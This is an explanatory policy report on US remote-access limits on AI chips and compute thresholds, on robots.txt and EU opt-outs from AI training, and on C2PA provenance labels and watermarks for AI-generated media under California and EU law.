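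Its legal basis is also open to dispute. Morrison Foerster calls some of its statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals contestable. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill, would add control over remote use to the export statute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) lists it among the legislation still to come.

### What happened in the first weeks

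The best-documented case is Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. In early November it was reportedly trying to rent Nvidia chips from European cloud companies, which American law did not prohibit at the time (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). In the week the United States announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

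Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval between releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a worst-case forecast, since BIS may grant some licences and Moonshot may find chips in China.

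Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its planned November release of the GLM-5.5 model. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies getting better at stopping Chinese developers from training on American models' answers, and said that the new rule could push the release into 2027. The first delay therefore had a cause other than the rule, and it will be hard to tell how much each contributes to later delays.

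Suppliers felt the change quickly. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and Asian data centres began approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. AIAIAI.FYI's *US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. It adds that Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. Some of this probably comes from the new licences for shipments to those countries, which began on the same day, rather than from the limit on renting.

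SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies may respond by training models in China and running them abroad. This would fit the rule, because developers can run a model on small blocks of chips that each stay below the limit. Training in China, however, would use the chips in shortest supply there. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts think the restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term and give China another reason to develop its own.

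### Compute thresholds as a trigger for duties

The remote-access rule uses computing power to decide who needs a licence, and other laws use it to decide which developers have safety duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

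American rules have mostly used 10^26, ten times as much. President Biden's revoked order used this figure, and the AI Diffusion Rule used it to decide which unpublished models needed an export licence. California adopted it in a 2025 law that requires developers to report serious safety incidents and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

Whether a training run crosses either threshold depends on its total compute, which is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's maximum speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the training time in seconds. For example, a developer might rent 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days and get 40% of their maximum speed.

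| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 |
| Maximum speed of each | 10^15 operations a second |
| Utilisation | 40% |
| Time | 90 days × 86,400 = 7,776,000 seconds |
| Total | about 6.2 × 10^25 operations |

The run passes the European threshold after about two weeks and would need 145 days to pass the American one.

The provider can't make the same calculation from its bills alone, because they don't include utilisation. If the chips had run at full speed, the total would have been 1.6 × 10^26 operations, above the American reporting threshold. To tell whether the developer had to report, the provider would need the power records or the developer's word. The answer also depends on what counts as an operation. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer could double its count without its model learning any more from the data.

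### Models that gain ability below the threshold

The threshold is based on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more capable. That was a good rule of thumb for years, but developers can now improve a model in several ways that add little to its measured training compute.

Developers can make a model much more capable with little extra computation by training it to reason through a long chain of steps before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model. The chips were H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, so at 40% utilisation the training took about 4 × 10^24 operations, under half the European threshold. DeepSeek then used about 147,000 more chip-hours, or 5% more, to turn V3 into a reasoning model called R1. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, V3 scored 39% and R1 scored 80%, about the same as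 OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time.

Reasoning models also use more computing each time they answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. In January 2025 a team led by Niklas Muennighoff at Stanford made one model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Without further training, its score on the same competition rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems out of 30.

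Muennighoff's team had built that model by distillation, using 1,000 questions with reasoning copied from one of Google's models. They started from an existing open model made by Alibaba and trained it for 26 minutes on 16 H100s:

16 × 10^15 × 1,560 seconds = about 2.5 × 10^19 operations

The fine-tuning used 400,000 times less computing than the European threshold. The resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics but did worse on science questions. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new developer only if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, so fine-tuning on this scale creates no new duties.

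Larger companies use the same methods. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computing to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, its weaker predecessor, because it put more effort into the later stages of training. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' answers in training, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

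Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models in July 2026 with comparatively little computing power (Yu, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. If he was right, K3 is poor evidence of what a developer can do with few chips, because the computing power used to train it probably understates what went into it.

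Cloud providers and chip sellers can't easily stop distillation, but the company that owns the stronger model can, by detecting and blocking customers who collect the model's answers in bulk. Z.AI's delay suggests that these measures have begun to work.

Thresholds still have advantages. A developer can work out in advance whether it will cross one, and nobody has to agree on how to measure danger. The European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold, and California counts any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer adds to an existing model toward its own. California's law reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is probably a better way to identify important developers than counting operations alone.

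A threshold can also cover too many models. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The number grows as chips improve, although many of those models are now far less capable than the best ones.

The November 2026 rule avoids one of these problems because it limits how much computing a customer can use at a time, whatever the purpose, so running a reasoning model counts as much as training one. The limit still allows substantial work. A developer with 750 H200s, just under the limit, would need about five months to supply the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek's V3.

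### How the cloud rules compare with health records

The American certificate for health records software reached nearly every hospital because Medicare and Medicaid paid for it. Nobody pays data centres to obey the November 2026 rule, and they bear the cost of checking their customers and may lose some of their best ones.

| | Certified health records | Data centres renting to Chinese companies |
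|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Medicare and Medicaid, through payments to hospitals that use certified products | The data centre, in lost customers and the cost of checks |
| Who checks | Accredited laboratories and certification bodies | The data centre checks its customers; BIS reviews licence applications |
| What a firm loses without approval | Most of its hospital customers | Its supply of new American chips |

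Losing approval would hurt most data centres that rent out AI chips, because customers want the newest generation and an operator that can't buy it will lose business within a few years. The threat is weaker against a company that has already installed its chips and plans to earn what it can from them before it closes. The loss of business is also gradual, while a Chinese customer pays rent every month.

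Compliance is also harder to check. A laboratory can test software before it goes on sale, but a data centre's customers change all the time, and most of the data centres that matter are in countries where American officials need permission to visit them. In the eClinicalWorks case, a user noticed the problem, and the False Claims Act rewarded him for reporting it. A technician in Johor who suspects that a customer is a front for a Chinese company could not bring such a case, because the data centre has claimed no federal money.

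The health department also used its certificate for a while to ask about the AI itself. No American cloud rule has covered whether a customer's model is accurate or safe. A government could require providers to rent large clusters only to developers that have filed a safety report. A provider could check that the report exists but not whether it is true, because it can't see the model.

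## Machine-readable opt-outs from AI training

Cloud providers usually can't see what data their customers train on, but website owners can try to control that data at the source by telling AI developers which pages not to use. Most who do this use robots.txt, a short text file that the Dutch software engineer Martijn Koster proposed in 1994 to manage early web robots. In the European Union, a line in this file can now determine whether a commercial AI developer may legally copy a page.

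### How robots.txt works

A crawler is a program that collects web pages automatically. *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) describes robots.txt as a plain text file at the root of a website that tells crawlers which parts they may request. A newspaper that wants to appear in Google's search results but not in OpenAI's training data might use the file to allow Google's search crawler and disallow OpenAI's training crawler.

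```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /
```

A newspaper can use its robots.txt file to ask GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay out while still admitting Googlebot, which collects pages for Google's search engine. Under GPTBot's name it writes `Disallow: /`, where the slash stands for the whole site. A crawler that the file doesn't mention may fetch everything, unless the newspaper adds a general rule for all crawlers. The newspaper therefore has to learn the name of every AI crawler or use a general rule that also blocks useful crawlers.

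A robots.txt file can't stop a crawler. A server sends its pages to anyone who asks, unless the owner separately blocks the request. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the format in 2022 and stated that its rules do not control access. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, and dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI, by ignoring the file, had broken a US law against bypassing access controls.

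### What European law added

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns and other information. This permission doesn't apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" (quoted in W3C, 2025). Article 3 gives research organisations and cultural heritage institutions a separate permission, which rightsholders can't opt out of.

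The AI Act then required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol*, the specification of a rival opt-out format, notes that this requirement applies wherever the company trained the model. The Commission can fine violators up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

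The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to following robots.txt, according to the Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, a commentary from a technology industry trade association. They also commit to following opt-out formats adopted by standards bodies, and other widely used formats that the various interests have "generally agreed" on at EU level. The copyright chapter also tells them not to bypass paywalls and similar barriers, to exclude known piracy sites and to give rightsholders a way to complain. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both must still obey the AI Act, but they can show compliance in other ways.

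### What courts count as machine-readable

The leading case concerns a photograph by Robert Kneschke. LAION, a German non-profit that published links to billions of captioned images for AI training, downloaded the photograph from a picture agency whose terms of use, written in ordinary English, banned automated downloading. In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION under the research exception, but suggested in passing that a plain-language ban might count as machine-readable because AI can understand it.

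The appeal court also ruled for LAION, in December 2025, but was stricter about the format. Software available in 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture, had to be able to recognise and act on the ban, and Kneschke had not shown that it could. González Otero, in *AI and copyright*, describes the change as a move from "machine-readable" to "machine-actionable". Because the test depends on the technology available at the time of copying, a plain-language ban might still work against a company that copies a page today, when software is much better, but a publisher would be unwise to rely on that.

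A correctly written robots.txt file can fail to reserve a publisher's rights against a crawler it does not name. In 2024 an Amsterdam court considered a claim by the newspaper group DPG Media and other publishers against HowardsHome, a news-monitoring company. The publishers' files named several AI crawlers, including GPTBot, but not the one HowardsHome used. The court found that the publishers had not reserved their rights against HowardsHome.

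The EU's highest court has yet to rule in its first case on generative AI, in which Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news portals, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. In an opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that it not answer the two questions about training. One reason, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), was that nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles.

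According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar still gave the provisional view that Article 4 generally permits training, provided the developer has lawful access and does not collect works from obviously illegal sources such as piracy sites. He also thinks a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it fetches a news article to answer a question. The opinion doesn't bind the court, but the court often follows such advice.

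### The IETF's vocabulary

A single signal for all crawlers would solve the Amsterdam problem. The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group in early 2025 to define one, partly because of the EU code. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) sets out the group's draft. A site could use it to state its wishes like this.

`train-ai=n, search=y`

The site refuses AI training but allows search. "Search" covers services whose main purpose is to direct people to the original page, and excludes AI summaries. If a crawler receives conflicting statements about the same page, the stricter one applies.

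The IETF's definition of training covers only models that generate content, so a company could train software to recognise faces in a newspaper's photographs without going against `train-ai=n`. The reservation in European law covers every kind of text and data mining. A site owner who uses only the IETF's terms may therefore reserve less than the law allows.

The group has taken longer than it planned. An earlier attempt to close the discussion failed, and an IETF meeting summary from March 2026 describes a decision to remove the disputed terms. The August 2026 draft still includes a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group has since made progress on "AI training" and mostly agreed on "search", at least provisionally. Members still disagree about "grounding", in which a chatbot retrieves a page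 to answer a question without training on it.

### The four companies' shortcut

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a simpler signal that Anthropic engineer Kevin Kelley had sent to the IETF group that day. The site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt rule but puts a purpose in place of the crawler's name. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reproduces the draft's example.

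```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This example opts everything except the press kit out of training. Google's software ignores lines in robots.txt that it doesn't recognise, so a signal that looks like a crawler's name is easier to introduce than a new kind of instruction. But a general rule for all crawlers does not count as this opt-out (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*), so site owners have to add the new lines themselves.

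| Company | When it will honour the signal | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | Its older opt-out tags stop working on 1 March 2027 |
| Google | Early 2027 | The signal will also keep pages out of the web sources that Gemini cites |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Its existing crawler controls stay |
| Anthropic | No date, but it has begun the work | |

The draft has no official status, but Cooper points out that the backing of the four largest search and AI companies may make it the usual method whatever the IETF decides. Cooper regrets that it has no matching signal for search, since Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market and could have made it easy for sites to allow search while refusing training. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary. It is only partly so in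 Europe, where developers that signed the code have promised to follow robots.txt and a court might well accept the new lines as a valid reservation of rights.

### The Commission's unfinished list

According to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, the Commission consulted from December 2025 to January 2026 on which other formats developers must recognise. It planned to hold workshops, publish a list of agreed formats and review the list at least every two years. Participants disagreed at the first workshop in June 2026, and the Commission delayed the second. In October, Creative Commons still complained in *Key Issues* (2026) that there was no agreed standard. The law may change before the list appears, because the European Parliament had already voted in March for new rules on AI and copyright, as Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for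 AI copyright* (2026) reports.

The seven formats under discussion include the TDM Reservation Protocol, which French publishers developed, and a scheme that writes the reservation into an image file. The Disruptive Competition Project argues that the publishers' format adds nothing to robots.txt and could contradict it, for instance if one file prohibits mining while the other admits GPTBot. The IETF's rule that the stricter statement applies would settle most such conflicts. The project also complains, fairly, that the Commission left technology trade associations out of the workshops, though the complaint comes from one of those associations.

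### How many sites restrict AI crawlers

By mid-2025, most of the popular websites had not used robots.txt to refuse AI crawlers. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for about a fifth of all websites, checked the 10,000 most popular domains that summer. Just over a third had a robots.txt file, and fewer than one in ten refused GPTBot in it.

The sites that AI developers most want are more restrictive than others. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 domains behind widely used training datasets. Within a year, owners had fully restricted about 5% of the text in C4, one of these datasets, and 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources.

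*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. This could make training data worse, because developers who obey the refusals would get a larger share of their data from misinformation sites.

| | Before refusals | After refusals |
|---|---|---|
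| Reputable sites | 1,000 | 400 |
| Misinformation sites | 100 | 91 |
| Misinformation sites as a share of all sites | 9% | 19% |

The real effect would be smaller, because many sites block only some crawlers, and developers filter their data and buy licences from publishers. Still, a rule that protects good journalism can reduce the amount of it in free AI training data.

### How many crawlers obey

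*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested compliance using a university's web logs. Over 40 days, the researchers changed the university's robots.txt in stages, from asking crawlers to slow down to banning them entirely, and tracked 130 bots that identified themselves. Under the full ban, they scored each bot by the share of its requests that went to robots.txt, the only file it was still allowed to open. A bot that read robots.txt once and then took nine pages would score 0.1.

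Bots complied less often as robots.txt rules became stricter. Crawlers run by search-marketing companies complied most often, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers, but individual bots varied widely. AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt at all, so their high compliance rate is hard to interpret.

Such measurements can err in both directions. The study counts only bots that identify themselves, so it misses those posing as ordinary browsers and probably overstates compliance across the web. But anyone can write a bot that calls itself GPTBot, and its bad behaviour will count against OpenAI unless the researcher checks where the requests came from.

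Figures from publishers' sites suggest that compliance with robots.txt got worse. TollBit, which charges AI companies for access to such sites, reported that 13% of AI bot requests ignored the file in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit gains if publishers believe that robots.txt doesn't work, but the increase is plausible. Rijo's explainer puts the figure at 15% for AI fetchers in Europe, where ignoring the file carries more legal risk than in most places. Many of these requests come from chatbots looking up a page for a user, and some companies argue that robots.txt doesn't apply when a person has asked for the page.

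### Blocking by network companies

A network company such as Cloudflare sits between a website and its visitors, so it can block crawlers instead of asking them to stay away. It identifies crawlers by comparing visitors' internet addresses with those AI companies publish and by looking for behaviour no human reader would show, such as opening hundreds of pages a minute.

In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites unless the owner allowed them. In December its chief executive said it had blocked 416 billion AI bot requests since July. That number shows how much crawling there is, but not how much text stayed out of training data, because a bot may try the same page many times or find the text on another site.

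Cloudflare also writes robots.txt files for customers who want it to. In September 2025 it announced that it would add a line to these files, which covered more than 3.8 million domains, accepting search and refusing training, as *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) notes. This one company's setting may have produced more opt-outs than years of publishers writing their own. A developer could argue in a European court that a default is not an express reservation by the rightsholder, since the site's owner may never have thought about it.

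Blocks can also fail, because a disguised crawler is much harder to stop than one that identifies itself. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary Chrome browser after sites had refused it. Cloudflare had set up new websites that banned all bots, then asked Perplexity about them and received detailed answers. Perplexity denied wrongdoing. It said that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that Perplexity's software was fetching pages for users.

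Blocking is also difficult to measure from outside. *Is Misinformation More Open?* sent requests under AI crawlers' names and found that some reputable news sites and some misinformation sites refused them. But a site that checks IP addresses might reject the researchers' imitation of GPTBot and still admit the real crawler.

### What an opt-out can't reach

Most of these signals apply to a web location, so they don't cover copies of the same work elsewhere. Suppose a newspaper opts out of AI training, but its article also appears on four partner sites, only one of which opts out. A crawler that obeys every opt-out can still collect the article from the other three. Piracy makes this worse, because an opt-out on a publisher's website doesn't prevent anyone from downloading a pirated copy elsewhere. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded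 pirated copies of their books.

The person who controls a site's robots.txt file is often not the person who made the work on the site. Keller and Thomson point out that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server. A photographer whose pictures are on an agency's site, or an illustrator who uses a portfolio service, may have no way to edit the file. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu et al., 2025) surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many artists did not know about it or could not change it on their sites.

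Storing an opt-out in an image's metadata would help it stay with copies of the image. The Disruptive Competition Project objects that websites routinely strip metadata when they compress images, that anyone can alter it, and that it goes out of date when the owner sells the rights. These are good reasons not to rely on metadata alone, but a site's robots.txt file doesn't cover copies on other sites.

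An opt-out also does not affect data a developer has already collected. OpenAI published GPTBot's name in August 2023, five months after it released GPT-4. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive many developers have trained on, has been collecting pages since 2008.

Some sites cannot refuse AI use of their pages without losing readers, because Googlebot collects pages both for ordinary search results and for the AI summaries that Google shows above them. Sites can list Google-Extended, a separate name, in robots.txt to refuse training for Gemini models and use in the Gemini app, but this does not cover the summaries. The UK's competition authority imposed a binding requirement on Google over this gap, and by June 2026 Google was testing an opt-out switch for site owners, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. Microsoft now lets sites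 refuse training, grounding or both and stay in Bing's search results, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*.

Finally, outsiders can't inspect a training set. A publisher can tell from its logs that GPTBot took a page despite a ban, but not what happened to a page that a crawler was allowed to take for search, which is the case the new signals are meant to cover. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including the largest 10% of the domains they scraped. A small portal like those of Like Company would probably not be on that list, so its owner would still have no proof that its pages were used for training.

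### Objections from developers, researchers and archivists

Some developers and their supporters would rather have fewer restrictions on training. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, argues that easier access to data helps AI companies but hurts rightsholders, and that no rule can maximise the benefit to both. Biga accepts the European opt-out as a compromise if the signals follow a standard format. Biga also says that copyright still applies to what a model produces, so the law need not protect authors at the training stage. This is a good argument when a chatbot repeats song lyrics, but it helps newspapers less, because copyright doesn't protect facts and a chatbot can report a newspaper's discoveries in its own words.

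Creative Commons, which publishes free licences for sharing creative work, says that uncertainty about the two mining exceptions harms public-interest research. It wants Article 3 broadened so that researchers can share their datasets and others can check the results. It also proposes an EU register of opt-outs, which would help honest developers deal with copies of a work if they could match the work to its entry.

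Archivists can lose access to websites because AI companies scrape archives. In August 2025 Reddit stopped the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine from saving most of its pages, saying that AI companies had been taking Reddit's content from the archive. Article 3 may protect a European library's right to copy a page for research, but it doesn't help the library if the server blocks its request for the page.

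### Whether format, law or blocking does the work

Site owners could refuse the large developers' crawlers well before the four companies agreed on a shared signal, so the new format mainly saves site owners work. This helps small sites, which won't keep a list of every crawler, and should increase the number of opt-outs. It won't change the behaviour of a company that ignores the older opt-out signals.

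European law gives the largest developers a reason to take opt-outs seriously, and it helped start the IETF's work. But the four companies have announced the same signal for the whole web, including the United States, where a judge has treated robots.txt as a polite request. They also want to avoid lawsuits, bad publicity and sites blocking them. Rightsholders lost cases in Hamburg and Amsterdam, so the legal threat to developers has so far come more from possible fines and future rulings than from past defeats.

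Only blocking works without the crawler's cooperation, and it probably does the most against companies that no European regulator is watching. It also adds legal protection, because Article 4 covers only works that a developer can lawfully access. A developer that disguises its crawler to get past a block may lose the right to mine the page, even if the owner never wrote a valid opt-out. The drawback is that a few network companies now decide, through their default settings, which crawlers can read a large part of the web.

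## Provenance labels in AI-generated media

Opt-outs concern the data that goes into an AI model, but California and the European Union also regulate the data attached to its output. They require AI companies to mark the pictures, sound and video their systems generate. A mark is useful only if the editing programs and social networks that later handle the file keep and read it, so California has given separate duties to AI companies, large platforms, sites that host models, and camera makers.

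### How a signed record works

These laws rely heavily on a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of one project by Adobe and another by the BBC and Microsoft. "Provenance" means where something came from and what has happened to it since. An AI image generator uses the standard roughly as follows.

1. The generator writes a list of statements about the picture, such as the date and the fact that an AI model made it.
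2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and adds the code to the list. This ties the record to one particular file.
3. It signs the list with a secret key that belongs to the company.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms whose key it is, and stores everything in the image file as a "manifest".
5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and decides whether it trusts the certificate.

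According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, trust in a record depends on who signed it. A reader who believes that OpenAI describes its own output honestly can rely on a record OpenAI has signed, but a signature from an unknown company gives little reason to trust the record. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the record since the company signed it, but the record may have been wrong from the start. The standard was not designed to determine whether a picture is authentic. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security critique, notes that the hash does not cover some parts of the file and that C2PA's supporters have sometimes oversold the standard.

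### How a watermark differs

An invisible watermark is in the picture itself. The generator changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that special software can recognise. Google's version is called SynthID.

| | Signed record | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the file, alongside the picture | In the pixels |
| What it can tell a viewer | Maker, tool, date and edits | Often little more than which company's tool made the picture |
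| Who can read it | Anyone with free software | Usually only people with access to the right detector |
| After a screenshot | Gone | Often still readable |
| Forgery | Hard without the signer's key | Possible without any key |

Watermarks generally survive ordinary handling better than deliberate attack. *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warns that compression and image editing can remove them. It also describes how someone could fake a watermark by passing a genuine photograph through an AI generator that adds the watermark but changes nothing else. The photograph then looks like a fake, which could help a politician deny that it is real.

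Watermarks and signed records work better together. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests putting an identifier in the watermark, so that if a screenshot destroys the signed record, software can look up the identifier in an online database and retrieve a copy. Someone has to run that database for as long as people share the picture.

### One picture from generator to social network

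Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a flooded town centre, crops it in Photoshop and posts it on a social network.

| Step | What should happen | How the record can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT makes the picture | OpenAI signs a record and adds a watermark | She uses a generator that does neither |
| She crops it | On export, Photoshop signs a second record that lists the edit and refers to the first | She uses a program that ignores C2PA, or crops a screenshot |
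| She posts it | The network reads the record and shows a label | The network compresses the picture and discards the record |
| Someone downloads it and posts it elsewhere | The second network reads the same record | The first network has already removed it |

C2PA advises software to make a new manifest only at significant points, such as creation or export, because signing takes time and may need an internet connection.

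The record can also mislead. If she takes a screenshot and opens it in Photoshop, the new record may correctly list the crop but contain nothing about AI, while the watermark still shows that an AI tool made the picture. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes how a cryptographically valid record can mislead in this way. A platform that checks only the signature would be fooled, but one that also checks the watermark would have good reason to look more closely.

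### California's four sets of duties

The committee describes California's plan as labelling AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real", and showing both labels prominently online. The state passed the first part in 2024. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed it to August 2026 and added three groups of companies. A third law, SB 1000, rewrote the AI companies' duties on 30 September 2026.

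| Who | Main duty | In force |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio; offer a free tool that reads it | 2 August 2026 |
| Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | Detect standard provenance data, show it to users, and not knowingly remove it | 1 January 2027 |
| Sites that host AI models for download | Not knowingly offer a generator that fails to add the hidden mark | 1 January 2027 |
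| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Mark recordings by default with the maker, device, date and time | 1 January 2028, for new products |

The hidden mark must identify the AI company, the system and the time, and include a unique identifier. Until September, the duty covered only companies with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), so the duty now applies to any generator open to the public in California, with a few exemptions such as video games without user-generated content.

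SB 1000 also requires the hidden marks that AI companies add to follow industry standards or work with them. Platforms have to read only marks that follow "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body, but AI companies could originally use any method. A company could therefore have complied with a private watermark that no platform had to look for. The law names no standard, though C2PA is the obvious candidate.

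The most disputed change removed the duty to offer users a visible label. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels make everything without one seem authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that a visible label is the easiest way for people to learn where a picture came from. Both points are right, and from January how easily people can learn a picture's origin will depend largely on how clearly platforms display the hidden data.

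The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately for AI companies, platforms and camera makers. A platform that broke one rule all year would owe:

365 × $5,000 = $1.825 million

The penalty is trivial for Meta or Google unless a court counts every picture stripped of its mark as a separate violation. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue, but there seem to have been no public cases so far. Violations of the platform duties would be easier for them to detect, because anyone can upload a marked picture, download it and see whether the mark is still there.

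*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes another change, announced on the same day as SB 1000, that prohibits the deletion of digital watermarks. This is probably AB 2713. According to an April summary, *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (California State Assembly, 2026), the bill would stop platforms from knowingly removing provenance data from files that users download. Platforms could instead offer the data separately, in a form that people can't easily attach to an unrelated picture.

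### The European duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Unlike California's law, it covers text as well as images, video and audio. Separately, "deployers", the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, must visibly disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that would falsely seem authentic. They must do the same for some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

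Both duties began on 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments gave generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks, and also postponed the rules for high-risk AI. There appear to have been no fines under the marking duty yet. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, is a voluntary guide that companies can sign and use to demonstrate compliance. It includes an optional EU icon for deepfakes. The experts who chaired the drafting of its marking rules called California's AI transparency law "instrumental" to their negotiations, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office. A company can therefore probably build one marking system for both the EU and California.

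The main gap in Europe's rules is that Article 50 of the AI Act does not require social networks to keep or read the marks. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society and lists labels for deepfakes as one way to do so, but they can choose other measures. The AI Act also exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, so someone who makes a deepfake of a politician for fun and posts it may not have to disclose that it is fake.

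### How often platforms show a label

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested the chain in September 2026. They asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic picture and video of a person walking down a street. Of the 17 resulting files, 15 carried marks that free tools could detect. They uploaded the files to four networks without declaring them AI-made, and checked for labels after 24 hours. The last column gives results that Rijsbosch and colleagues report from a test earlier in 2026 by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception.

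| Network | Uploads with a label | Share | Indicator's earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% | 14% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% | about half |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% | about a third |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% | not tested |
| All four | 36 of 59 | 61% | |

The two tests used different tools and few files, so the table does not measure progress precisely. Still, Instagram's rise is too large for the choice of tools alone to explain.

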